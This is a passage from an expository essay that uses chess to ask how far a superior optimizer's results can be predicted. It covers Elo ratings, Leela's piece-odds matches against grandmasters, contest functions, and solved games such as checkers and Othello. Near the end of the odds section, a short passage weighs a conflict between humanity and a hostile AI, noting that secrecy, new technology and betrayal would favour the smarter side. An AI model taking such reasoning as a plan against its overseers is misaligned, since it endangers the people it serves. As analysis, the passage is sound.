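The onlooker can be ignorant of what will happen even though the rules of chess are public and no piece is hidden. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which restates the example with the chess program Stockfish 17, explains that the rules settle the consequences of every move, but nobody can work them all out. An onlooker with unlimited computing power could, and would therefore know Deep Blue's move in each critical position of the simplified game. That onlooker would no longer make the same forecast for both machines.

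This combination of doubt about a more capable agent's actions and confidence in their result is called Vingean uncertainty. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer whose editor told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent character. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the related claim that, where perfect play is out of reach, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If they could, they could play just as well by copying those moves.

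As one reader objected, a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by carrying out its program with pencil and paper. But the same person could then use those calculations to play as well as Deep Blue, so the link between predicting and playing holds. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who managed one a minute would need about 68,000 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

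*Transcendence* (2024) studied something close to RandomBlue, chess models that had learned to imitate human players. A model that picks moves at random, weighted by its own predictions, sometimes blunders. Lowering its "temperature", which shifts probability towards the most likely moves, makes blunders rarer, and the model can then play better than the people it learned from. The paper attributes this to different players making different mistakes, so the best moves stand out when a model combines their choices.

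### What a surprising move means

Yudkowsky groans when a superior opponent plays a move he thought very unlikely, because the opponent has probably seen something he missed, but he chuckles when RandomBlue plays the same move, because it has probably blundered. The same is true in the simplified game, where the worse-looking move is certainly right if Deep Blue plays it but wrong 80% of the time if RandomBlue does.

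Yudkowsky adds that the more a superior player's move surprises him, the surer he becomes of losing. This holds only if he is already sure that the player is superior. Suppose an onlooker thinks either machine is equally likely to be playing. Before the move, the chance that the move will be right is 84%. The chance falls to 60% after a worse-looking move and rises to 90% after a better-looking one. The move doesn't help to identify the machine, since both play worse-looking moves equally often, so the onlooker has to learn the player's strength some other way.

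### Turning a record into a probability

In chess that knowledge usually comes from earlier results, which the Elo rating system summarizes in one number per player. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it so that the difference between two ratings gives the expected score:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, d is −400, so 10^(d/400) is 0.1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or 90.9%. The expected score is 64.0% with a 100-point advantage and 99.0% with an 800-point advantage. Every additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten.

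After a game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiplier is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 who wins gains 20 × (1 − 0.76) = 4.8 points. The rating of a player who keeps scoring better than expected will rise until their expected scores match their results.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it is higher than the probability of winning whenever draws are possible. A contributor to the discussion *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* noted that a score of 76% could consist of 76% wins and 24% losses, or of 52% wins and 48% draws. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a Lichess post from February 2026, works through a typical case among strong grandmasters. White is rated 2600 and Black 2550, and moving first is worth about another 35 points. White's expected score is 62%. White wins only 35.6% of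 games, draws 52.8% and loses 11.6%, so a prediction that White will win would be wrong almost two times out of three.

Draws are less common when the rating gap is larger. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) reports that when White is rated 2500 and Black 2300, White wins 69.3% of games and draws 17.3%. Kasparov's rating peaked at 2851, so if Mr. G is a strong grandmaster rated 2600, the formula gives Kasparov an expected score of 81%, counting a draw as half a point. If 30% of games were drawn, he would win 66% and lose 4%. Kasparov is the clear favourite, but the forecast that he would win a single game against Mr. G is much less certain than the forecast that he would beat Yudkowsky.

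Rating gaps are even smaller at the very top. Before the 2026 world championship match, the challenger Javokhir Sindarov was rated 2782 and the champion Gukesh Dommaraju 2710, according to Sportal.bg's *Синдаров с рекордна преднина в ранглистата пред световния шампион* (2026). The formula gives Sindarov an expected score of 60% per game, or about 8.4 points out of 14. A player with such an edge can easily fail to win a short match. Magnus Carlsen's 81-point advantage over Sergey Karjakin in 2016 gave him an expected score of 7.4 points out of 12, but the match was tied 6–6 and went to a tie-break.

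### How accurate the formula is

The statistician Jeff Sonas compared the formula with the results of official games. The figures below come from Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, and Sonas (2020), in *What's Wrong With the Elo System?*

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Actual score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 68% | All classical games over about five years |
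| About 400 | 89% | 81.5% | Players in the 1900s against the 1400s to 1600s, 2017–2019 |
| 500 | 95% | 85% | All classical games in recent years |
| About 800 | 99% | 96% | Players in the 1900s against the 1100s, 2017–2019 |

The stronger players won most of the points, but fewer than the formula predicted. At a rating gap of 800 points, they fell short by only three percentage points, but this meant the weaker players scored about four times as much as predicted. Grandmasters also fell short. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas's count of 199 games from 2022 and 2023 in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 192 points. At an expected score of 99%, they would have dropped about two points, but they dropped seven.

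Sonas concluded that the ratings were too spread out. Many newcomers, often children, received first ratings below their real strength and then took points from established players, who became underrated too. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating, so a 500-point advantage worked like one of about 300 points.

In March 2024 the International Chess Federation moved these ratings closer together, raising players at 1000 to 1400, for example, and leaving those at 2000 unchanged. Sonas's simulations suggested that this would remove about two thirds of the error. Milvang adjusted older ratings in a similar way and fitted a model to 7.67 million games. At a gap of 400 points, the resulting program gives the stronger player about 91% when the two ratings average 1700, and about 89% when they average 2300. Both are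 close to the formula's 90.9%. But Milvang corrected the ratings after the games were played, so this good fit to past results doesn't show that the method would predict new ones.

Games between chess programs provide a comparison in which none of the players are improving children. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results from volunteers who test programs against one another. In a form of chess with shuffled starting positions, the program Stash 37.0 scored 9.3% over 680 games against opponents rated 392 points higher on average, where the formula gives 9.5%. Prelude was rated 307 points below its opponents and scored 14.9%, where the formula gives 14.6%.

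These ratings come from the same games, so close agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. The agreement is also not always close. In another form of chess on the same page, Tcheran v12.0 scored 21.5% over 300 games against opponents rated 143 points higher, where the formula gives 30.5%. The group's software treats draws differently from the plain formula, which may explain part of the difference.

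### Opponents in the record

Kasparov earned his rating against people who were trying to beat him. They studied his games, prepared openings against him and looked for the moves that would give him the most trouble. We can therefore predict that he will beat Mr. G without assuming that success against chance obstacles carries over to a determined opponent. We would need that assumption for the driver, who had never faced a rival blocking the bridges.

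A general belief that Kasparov is a powerful optimizer would not be enough to predict that he will beat Mr. G. Suppose that each had played 1,000 games, all against a machine that chose its moves at random. Both would have won nearly every game, and so would a decent club player. These results would show that all three can checkmate an opponent who does not resist, but they would give no reason to expect Kasparov to beat Mr. G. Evidence that Kasparov has an excellent memory and plans far ahead would help a little, but Mr. G has these qualities too, and only results against opponents who resist show how much the difference between the two players affects who wins.

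The new opponent also has to resemble the earlier ones, and the game has to start on the usual terms, with neither side missing a piece. Ratings allow forecasts about two players who have never met because games against other people connect them. Without such connections, the numbers mean little. Banks lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 for one form of chess and 3829 for another. If we subtract Sindarov's 2782 from the first figure, the formula gives the program 99.95%, but that percentage has no basis because the program and the grandmaster earned their ratings against separate groups of opponents. In *Real engine ELO*, a discussion De Billoëz opened, another contributor made the same point about two lists of programs, calling them unconnected pools of players.

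Even within one pool, a single rating per player cannot account for one player being unusually good against a particular opponent. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can fit all three facts. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the assumption that one fixed number per player determines the chances in every game, and rejected it for all eight datasets, which included online chess, Go and tennis. Yet Elo and similar systems predicted the next result about as well as more flexible systems, and often better, because most players had too few games for the flexible systems to estimate who did well against whom. A rating can therefore predict results well against ordinary opponents but overestimate a player's chances against an opponent who exploits a weakness.

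### When more skill makes no difference

In noughts and crosses, a careful child can learn never to lose, after which even a very intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. Skill still matters against someone who makes mistakes, but a player who already exploits every mistake cannot improve further. The game is also small enough for us to work out all the good moves, so a superior player cannot surprise us with a better one.

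Draughts is much larger, but researchers have proved that it ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, says that almost everyone believes the same of chess. Players still lose because chess is too complex for anyone to play perfectly. A full game starts with 32 pieces, and the complete tables of best play for positions with up to seven pieces already fill 140 terabytes.

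People can fail even when theory guarantees success. With king and queen against king and rook, the stronger side can normally force the capture of the rook within 31 moves, well under the 50 that the rules allow. In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried it against a computer that used a table to find perfect defensive moves. He failed. After extensive study he tried again and took the rook on the fiftieth move.

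If chess is a draw with perfect play, Kasparov can beat Mr. G from the starting position only if Mr. G makes a mistake. Mr. G's record is good evidence of how often he makes mistakes.

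## Chess with pieces removed

If Kasparov started without his queen, Mr. G could make several mistakes and still win. Chess players call this handicap "piece odds", meaning that the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Odds games show how far skill can make up for a bad start, because the players can increase the handicap one piece at a time.

### An amateur beats Stockfish

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023) describes a series of odds games that the blogger titotal played against the program Stockfish 14 to test the claim that nobody can expect to beat a far superior opponent. titotal was rated roughly 1100 and Stockfish an estimated 3549. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million.

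| Stockfish starts without | Material, titotal to Stockfish | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 39 to 36 | None in a few games |
| A rook | 39 to 34 | About 2% (one win in roughly 50 games) |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | About 50% (two wins in four games) |
| The queen | 39 to 30 | About 90% (nine wins in ten games) |

The material column uses the traditional values of nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. With an extra queen, titotal avoided risks and exchanged pieces whenever possible. The extra queen gives a lead of 39 to 30, or 30%. If each side then loses all its bishops and knights, the lead becomes 27 to 18, or 50%, and Stockfish has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

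A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, yet titotal did far worse with the extra rook. A rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish played the opening at almost full strength. By the time the rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. The samples are small, and two wins in four games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. But nine wins in ten games are enough to show that an extra queen greatly improved titotal's otherwise hopeless chances.

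The same piece is worth more to a better player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around the level of an international master, the title below grandmaster. He put it at about 600 points for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake.

titotal concluded that some disadvantages in resources are too large for any level of intelligence to overcome. The games support something narrower, that an amateur with an extra queen can beat Stockfish as its programmers built it. titotal noticed a possible weakness in the engine, suggesting that a grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds by choosing traps that an amateur would fall into. In *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, a player rated about 1300 also reports beating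 Stockfish at queen odds, and suspects that an engine trained to play short of material would win easily.

### The trouble with assuming perfect replies

Stockfish looks for the move that gives the best result if the opponent replies as well as possible. This works very well from an equal position, because a move that holds up against the best reply also holds up against any other. But when Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so assuming perfect play gives it little basis for choosing among them.

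In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, Kaufman (2024) discussed a position in which one move gave up a rook and another allowed a brilliant checkmating combination. Losing a rook is ordinarily better than being checkmated, but Kaufman preferred to allow the combination because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning.

An engine that assumes its opponent will find the best reply can choose a much worse move. Suppose it is a knight down and has two possible moves. One exchanges pieces and leaves it a 15% chance of winning whatever the opponent does. The other sets a trap that leaves it a 5% chance if the opponent finds the right reply, but a 70% chance if the opponent plays a natural-looking wrong one. Expecting the right reply, the engine compares 5% with 15% and exchanges pieces. If 60% of human opponents would fall for the trap, setting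 it would give the engine a 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 5% = 44% chance of winning.

The standard form of Leela Chess Zero, a free engine developed by volunteers, assumes perfect play and has the same problem, as Shawn (2024) notes in *Search Question*. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chances. Its search then examines positions, giving increasing attention to the moves that turn out best for each player. The deeper it searches, the more reliably it finds the replies that defeat its own traps, so it stops setting them.

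*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changed how the search treats the opponent. For the opponent's turns, the program examines a small number of continuations in the normal way, then freezes the proportion of times it has tried each reply. If it has tried the natural-looking reply seven times and the correct one three times, it keeps assuming a 70% chance of the natural-looking reply, however bad that reply proves to be. It searches its own turns as thoroughly as before. Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent.

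| Positions searched per move | Wins with standard search | Wins with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the standard method, searching 25 times as many positions lowered Leela's win rate from 35% to 25%. This conflicts with the expectation that a stronger optimizer will hit its target more often. The extra search made Leela better at finding the moves that hold out best against perfect play, but those moves were not the most likely to win against an imperfect opponent.

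### Training against human mistakes

The Leela developers began with a cruder remedy, a setting called contempt. *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, by grandmaster Matthew Sadler, explains that the user can specify that the opponent is, say, 400 points weaker, and Leela will sharpen its play accordingly. In March 2024 Leela played with this setting in a knight-odds match against the Czech grandmaster David Navara, who won 7–3. Sadler (2024) describes the match in *GM David Navara*.

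Leela Chess Zero's network had learned chess from games in which both sides started with all their pieces, and it played worse as more of its own were removed. According to *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), it sometimes played as if its missing bishops were still on the board and neglected the pawns left weak by their absence.

The volunteers therefore trained new networks on odds games. Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes how the team took an existing Leela network and generated between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which Leela, a piece or more down, faced networks that imitate human players. One of these was Maia, a family of programs trained on games between people. The two sides never swapped roles, so the new network learned to play odds chess for one colour and to expect human moves from the other. In February 2025 the team added Joshi's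 search, which raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 points.

The resulting programs keep pieces on the board, complicate the position and avoid even exchanges, the opposite of titotal's strategy. Some of this would make sense against anyone. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, argues that it is better to be behind by nine units to eight than by five to four, whoever the opponent is. Another contributor thought the tricks would work well on people but probably not on other engines. Kaufman disagreed, though he accepted that the programs' advantage over a normal engine was probably smaller when the opponent was another engine. His clearest evidence came from tests against programs trained on human games, but such tests cannot distinguish good odds play in general from skill at exploiting human error.

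Training for one handicap also helped with others. In Kaufman's *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, a network trained for rook odds was about 100 points stronger than its predecessor when playing without two knights, two bishops or several other combinations of pieces, at least against programs that imitate people.

### Nakamura, Jerusalem and Xiong

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played 16 games against Leela at knight odds in May 2025. Each player had three minutes, plus two seconds per move. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Nakamura won the first game, drew two and lost 13, a score of 14–2 to Leela. He did better than other players from the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win.

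About two months later Nakamura played 14 games at rook odds with the same time limit, moving first in eight of them. He expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, but Leela won 9.5–4.5, with seven wins, five draws and two losses. Kaufman had upgraded the hardware between the matches but thought this had probably helped only a little.

A stricter test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how 19 strong players met at a club and played Leela over the internet. Most of them played on real boards, and their moves were entered afterwards. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Wins and draws earned prize money, and the setting ruled out cheating.

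In the 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew eight and lost five. Its opponents' average rating was 2166. The Elo formula predicts a score of 22 points out of 31 for a player rated 155 points higher, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. Twelve of the 17 opponents were aged 12 to 23 and may have been underrated, so the true figure may be higher. Kaufman's project estimates that someone rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook at this time limit.

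The human players lost without playing badly. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, gives each player an accuracy score based on Stockfish's analysis. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Typically Leela gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by the human made the game close, then won after the human made further small errors.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela at odds of queen for knight. Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without one knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, at three minutes a side. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

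Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with an official blitz rating above 2700, won the prize with a total score of 20–14, although he lost more games than he won on his first day. Felix Xie came closest to matching him, with 25–32, and nobody else scored much above 30%. Xiong said he had benefited from playing many one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds. Leela had no network trained for this handicap and used one made for rook odds.

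### Thinking time

Leela usually moves within a second or two, so a longer time limit mainly helps the human. Knight-odds results suggest that it helps considerably.

| Opponent | Time limit (minutes + seconds per move) | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3+2 | 8.5–0.5 |
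| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | 3+2 | 14–2 |

The first result comes from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), and the two January results come from *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost heavily within days of a win by Benjamin, who was 60 and rated 2473.

Time was only part of the explanation. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* says that Benjamin won his first two games by reaching closed positions with symmetrical pawns, a long-standing weakness of chess engines. After the third game, the team let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew the other four, but five games are too few to show that the extra search improved its results.

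The comparison at rook odds rests on more games. Against top-50 grandmasters, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds per move, Leela performed like a player rated 2909, with 39 wins, 11 draws and nine losses. In Jerusalem it performed like a player rated 2321. The difference of about 600 points is larger than the roughly 500 points by which people's play usually improves from blitz to classical chess.

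Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz results prove little because it is too easy to overlook something simple with three minutes on the clock. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely accept long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in slow games. He also said Leela's performance would be several hundred points lower at long time limits. Whittington's objection is a good reason not to use the blitz scores to measure what an extra piece is worth to a careful player. It applies less to the Jerusalem results, where people had time to think and still lost more than half their games.

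### What the online records leave out

By December 2025, Leela's odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts part of this record by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating, and gives reasons to think the results make Leela look stronger than it is. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing keep playing. Many also play as fast as Leela and do worse than they would against a person. One reader added that players may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch.

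Another reader, with a blitz rating of around 2470, played about 70 games against Leela at queen odds. The player lost the first few, gradually worked out what to do, and stopped once their total score had passed 50%. That total makes the contest look even, although the player was clearly winning by the end.

A single user can also distort a group's results, as one who had played more than a thousand games did by producing a spike among players rated 1400 to 1499. The graphs also combine games in which Leela had White with those in which it had Black, and color matters at queen odds. In *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports a break-even blitz rating of 2767 when Leela had White and 2607 when it had Black.

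Leela can still lose if it starts with enough pieces missing. A reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess played against Leela with its bishops and knights removed. The reader won after about nine attempts, one of which ended in stalemate.

### How decisive an advantage is

Economists who study conflict describe the effect of unequal resources with a contest success function. A common form is

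p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' resources, p is the probability that the side with resources a wins, and m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. If m is zero, resources make no difference and each side has a 50% chance. A side with twice the other's resources has a 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, chance of winning if m = 1, and a 16/(16 + 1), or 94%, chance if m = 4.

The function has the same form as the Elo formula. Dividing the top and bottom by a^m gives p = 1/(1 + (b/a)^m), where (b/a)^m replaces 10^(d/400). An advantage in resources is therefore worth 400 × m × log₁₀(a/b) rating points. A two-to-one advantage is worth 120 points if m = 1 and 482 points if m = 4.

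This lets us calculate how much skill would cancel out a given disadvantage, if we assume that skill and resources each multiply the odds of winning. A player who is 400 points stronger has ten-to-one odds of winning when resources are equal. If m = 1, that skill makes up for having one tenth of the opponent's resources. If m = 4, it makes up for a disadvantage of only 1.8 to one, because 1.8⁴ is about ten.

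The function also shows why the side ahead wants to exchange pieces. Only the ratio of a to b matters, and equal exchanges increase it. With m = 4, a lead of nine to eight gives a 62% chance of winning and a lead of five to four gives 71%.

In titotal's games, m would have to be much larger. Removing the queen multiplied the odds by about 12 million, from 1.3 million to one against to nine to one in favour. The ratio of material was only 1.3 to one, so m has to be about 62. The same calculation gives about 74 for the rook and 84 for the two bishops. No single m fits all three, partly because the traditional piece values overrate a rook that is still in its corner. Kaufman estimates that at the start of a game a rook is worth about four times as much as a particular pawn, a bishop 3.5 times and a queen eight times. The exact values of m mean little because the calculation also relies on the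 Elo formula at a gap of almost 2,450 points, far beyond the range in which anyone has checked it against results.

### A forecast that did not survive an upgrade

Early in 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the new queen-odds bot at roughly 1800 on the site's rapid scale. titotal's rapid rating there was 1600, which gives an expected score of 24% against the bot. Fitting m to titotal's ten earlier queen-odds games would have predicted that a similar player with an extra queen would keep winning about 90% of the time.

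This was still the ordinary network with the contempt setting. Leela is about as strong as Stockfish in normal chess, so the same calculation gives an m of about 49 instead of 62. The missing piece and titotal's rating are the same in both calculations, but the engine chose its moves differently. By spring 2025, a player with an extra queen needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even against Leela at 3+2 when Leela played White, while titotal's blitz rating was 1200.

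The value of m therefore depends on how well the stronger side plays from behind and how well the weaker side uses its lead, as well as on the rules of chess. Upgrading the engine can make a forecast wrong even if the rules and handicap stay the same. Benjamin's win in January 2025 was good evidence about the version of Leela he faced, but by the end of that year the project estimated that a player needed a rating of about 2600 to score evenly against Leela in classical chess with an extra knight.

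### Contests without a board

These numbers are hard to apply to a business rivalry or a war. Chess players agree roughly on what a queen is worth, but there is no common unit for troops, money, secrecy and allies, so we cannot say which real disadvantage corresponds to a missing queen. The forecast also depends heavily on m, which we don't know.

Chess rules out much of what a clever side might otherwise use. Neither player can hide a piece, invent a new one or make an opposing piece change sides. titotal, considering a conflict between people and a hostile AI, accepted that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side. But titotal pointed out that the imbalance of resources could be far greater than in any odds game, particularly if people discovered the AI while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

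Odds players can also practise. Leela's developers generated hundreds of thousands of games against imitations of its future opponents, and losing those games did no harm. Xiong could lose on his first day, learn from it and come back. In a conflict that happens only once, a side that misjudges its opponent may not get another chance.

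## Two equally strong players

In the odds games, one side had more skill and the other had more material. When both are equal, the argument for trusting a strong optimizer applies to both players. Suppose two copies of Stockfish play each other. White is a strong optimizer with a long record of wins, and it ranks the positions that White has won above all others. A forecaster who considers only these facts will expect the game to end in White's target region. By the same reasoning, the forecaster should also expect Black to win, but no position is a win for both.

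The forecaster cannot be confident both that White will win and that Black will win. The two sets of winning outcomes do not overlap, so if White has a 90% chance of winning, Black has at most a 10% chance. The evidence about the two copies is identical apart from who moves first, so neither can have much more than a 50% chance, and each has less if draws are possible. If 98% of games between them end in draws, each wins about 1%.

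The mistake is to assume that current conditions resemble those in which the optimizer made its record. Most of Stockfish's wins came against weaker opponents. The Elo formula corrects for this by giving two equally rated players an expected score of 50% each, but it doesn't predict how often they will draw, which depends on the game.

### Eight stones

A small game shows how much the outcome depends on the opponent. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile of eight, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The optimizer moves first.

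The game is easiest to analyse from the end. With one, two or three stones left, the player to move takes them all and wins. With four left, every move leaves one, two or three, so the player to move loses if the other side plays well. With five, six or seven left, the player to move can leave four and win. With eight left, every move leaves five, six or seven, so the player to move loses again. Whatever the optimizer takes from eight, a perfect opponent then takes enough to leave four.

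Suppose instead that the opponent picks each legal move with equal probability. The optimizer takes one stone and leaves seven. (Taking two or three would be equally good.) With probability 2/3 the opponent leaves five or six, and the optimizer can then leave four and win. With probability 1/3 the opponent leaves four. The optimizer then takes one stone, and the opponent takes the remaining three with probability 1/3. The opponent therefore wins with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the optimizer with probability 8/9.

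| Stones left when the optimizer moves | Opponent cooperates | Opponent moves at random | Opponent plays perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 89% | 0% |

If both sides moved at random from eight stones, the first player would win about 46% of the time, so a win is a target of 1.1 bits. The target is the same size against all three opponents, and the optimizer plays as well as anyone could, but its chance of winning ranges from 100% to zero. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* asked what happens to such calculations when a domain makes some desirable situations impossible. In this game, the rules allow the optimizer to win from eight stones, but a competent opponent prevents it.

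With nine stones, the optimizer could take one and win against any opponent. An observer can predict a game between two perfect players just by checking whether the number of stones is a multiple of four.

### Finding every forced win

The same method works for any game with a finite number of positions in which two players move in turn, see everything and leave nothing to chance. To find every position from which White can force a win:

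1. Put all the positions that White has already won into a set F.
2. Add each position in which White is to move and at least one legal move leads into F.
3. Add each position in which Black is to move and has legal moves, all of which lead into F.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing left to add.

The second and third steps differ because White needs only one good move but has to be ready for every reply. *Massively Parallel Proof-Number Search for Impartial Games and Beyond* (2025) gives the same rule for games like the one with stones, where a position is a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. White wins from any position in F by always moving to one that entered F earlier, which also prevents positions from repeating. F is like the basin of attraction in Flint's definition of an optimizing system, except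 that an opponent chooses the disturbances.

From any position outside F, Black can avoid losing. If it is White's turn, every move stays outside F, since otherwise step 2 would have added the position. If it is Black's turn, at least one move stays outside F, since otherwise step 3 would have added the position. Running the procedure again for Black gives the set of positions from which Black can force a win. So exactly one of these is true of every position: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

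This result is usually named after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. It applies to chess, but nobody has proved which of the three cases holds for the starting position. At most one of the two predictions about Stockfish and its copy can describe a forced outcome, and neither does if chess is a draw with perfect play.

### Choosing at the same moment

Zermelo's result requires each player to see the other's move before replying, so it doesn't apply to matching pennies, where two players put down a coin at the same moment. One wins if the coins show the same side, and the other wins if they differ. Neither can force a win. If a player shows heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can reduce that player's chance of winning to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 50%. By choosing p = 50%, the player wins half the time whatever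 the opponent does.

In 1928 the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann proved that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests has a balance of this kind, provided that they may choose at random. This is the minimax theorem:

max over x of [min over y of E(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of E(x, y)] = v

Here x and y are the two players' strategies, which may be random mixtures of moves, and E(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff. The first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, and the second can prevent the first from averaging more. In matching pennies, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, v is ½. In chess, neither player needs to choose moves at random, and v is the result of perfect play.

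When two perfect players play matching pennies, the result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Even an observer who knew both players' programs could not predict the winner better than chance, as long as the players' choices were truly random. By contrast, an observer who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat a beginner.

Playing heads half the time also wins only half the games against a poor opponent. To exploit the opponent's weakness, a player has to give up the guarantee of winning half. A player trying to match an opponent who shows heads 70% of the time can win 70% of the games by always playing heads, but will lose every game if the opponent notices and switches to tails.

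A random choice would also help the driver whose rival can close bridges on the way to the airport. If the rival can close only one of the three bridges, and the driver must commit to one without knowing which is closed, choosing at random gets the driver through with probability 2/3. The rival can prevent the driver from doing better by closing a bridge at random. Against a perfect rival, a forecaster should therefore give the driver a 2/3 chance of arriving, however skilled the driver is.

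### Solved games

Solving a game means working out the result of perfect play. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, distinguish three levels of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also know a strategy that achieves the result from the start, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise. The game with stones is strongly solved.

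"Checkers Is Solved" presents a weak solution of checkers, the form of draughts played in North America, and shows that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. The work began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at once at its peak in 1992.

Part of the proof worked backwards, as in the game with stones. The program evaluated every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. The tables cover 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. The tables for up to eight pieces had originally taken seven years, but when the team restarted the project in 2001, computers had improved so much that the same work took a month. One position with ten pieces has a forced win that takes 279 individual moves.

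The rest of the proof was a forward search from the start of the game, following each line of play until it reached the tables. This took about 10¹⁴ steps, or one for every five million positions in the game. Most positions could be skipped because a player who wants to be safe needs only one good answer to each opposing move. With b moves available at each of d turns, a full search covers about b^d positions, but in the best case only about b^(d/2) of them need checking.

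A strategy that never loses may still be poor at winning. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the stored proof doesn't necessarily show how to take advantage of it. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives a similar warning about a program that never loses at Othello. We can confidently predict that such a program won't lose, but not that it will beat a beginner.

Othello, with about 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw with perfect play. Takizawa listed nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares and found 2,587 whose results would together settle the game. Proving those results meant solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searching 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. At the search speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

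Othello seems to be the largest popular game solved so far. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) still lists chess and Go as unsolved, and Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* said the same of chess in December 2026. Researchers are working on Go one board size at a time, and *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) adds values for more boards.

Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰. Takizawa thought chess might be the next major game to be solved, but that this might take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers. Solving chess would not require examining every game, because many games pass through the same positions and a search can leave out many others, as the checkers proof did. A 2019 essay in the London Review of Books makes the task sound more hopeless by counting games instead of positions. It says that if every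 atom in the galaxy were a supercomputer that had been running since the Big Bang, they would still not have examined the 10¹²⁰ or so typical chess games.

### Draws at the top

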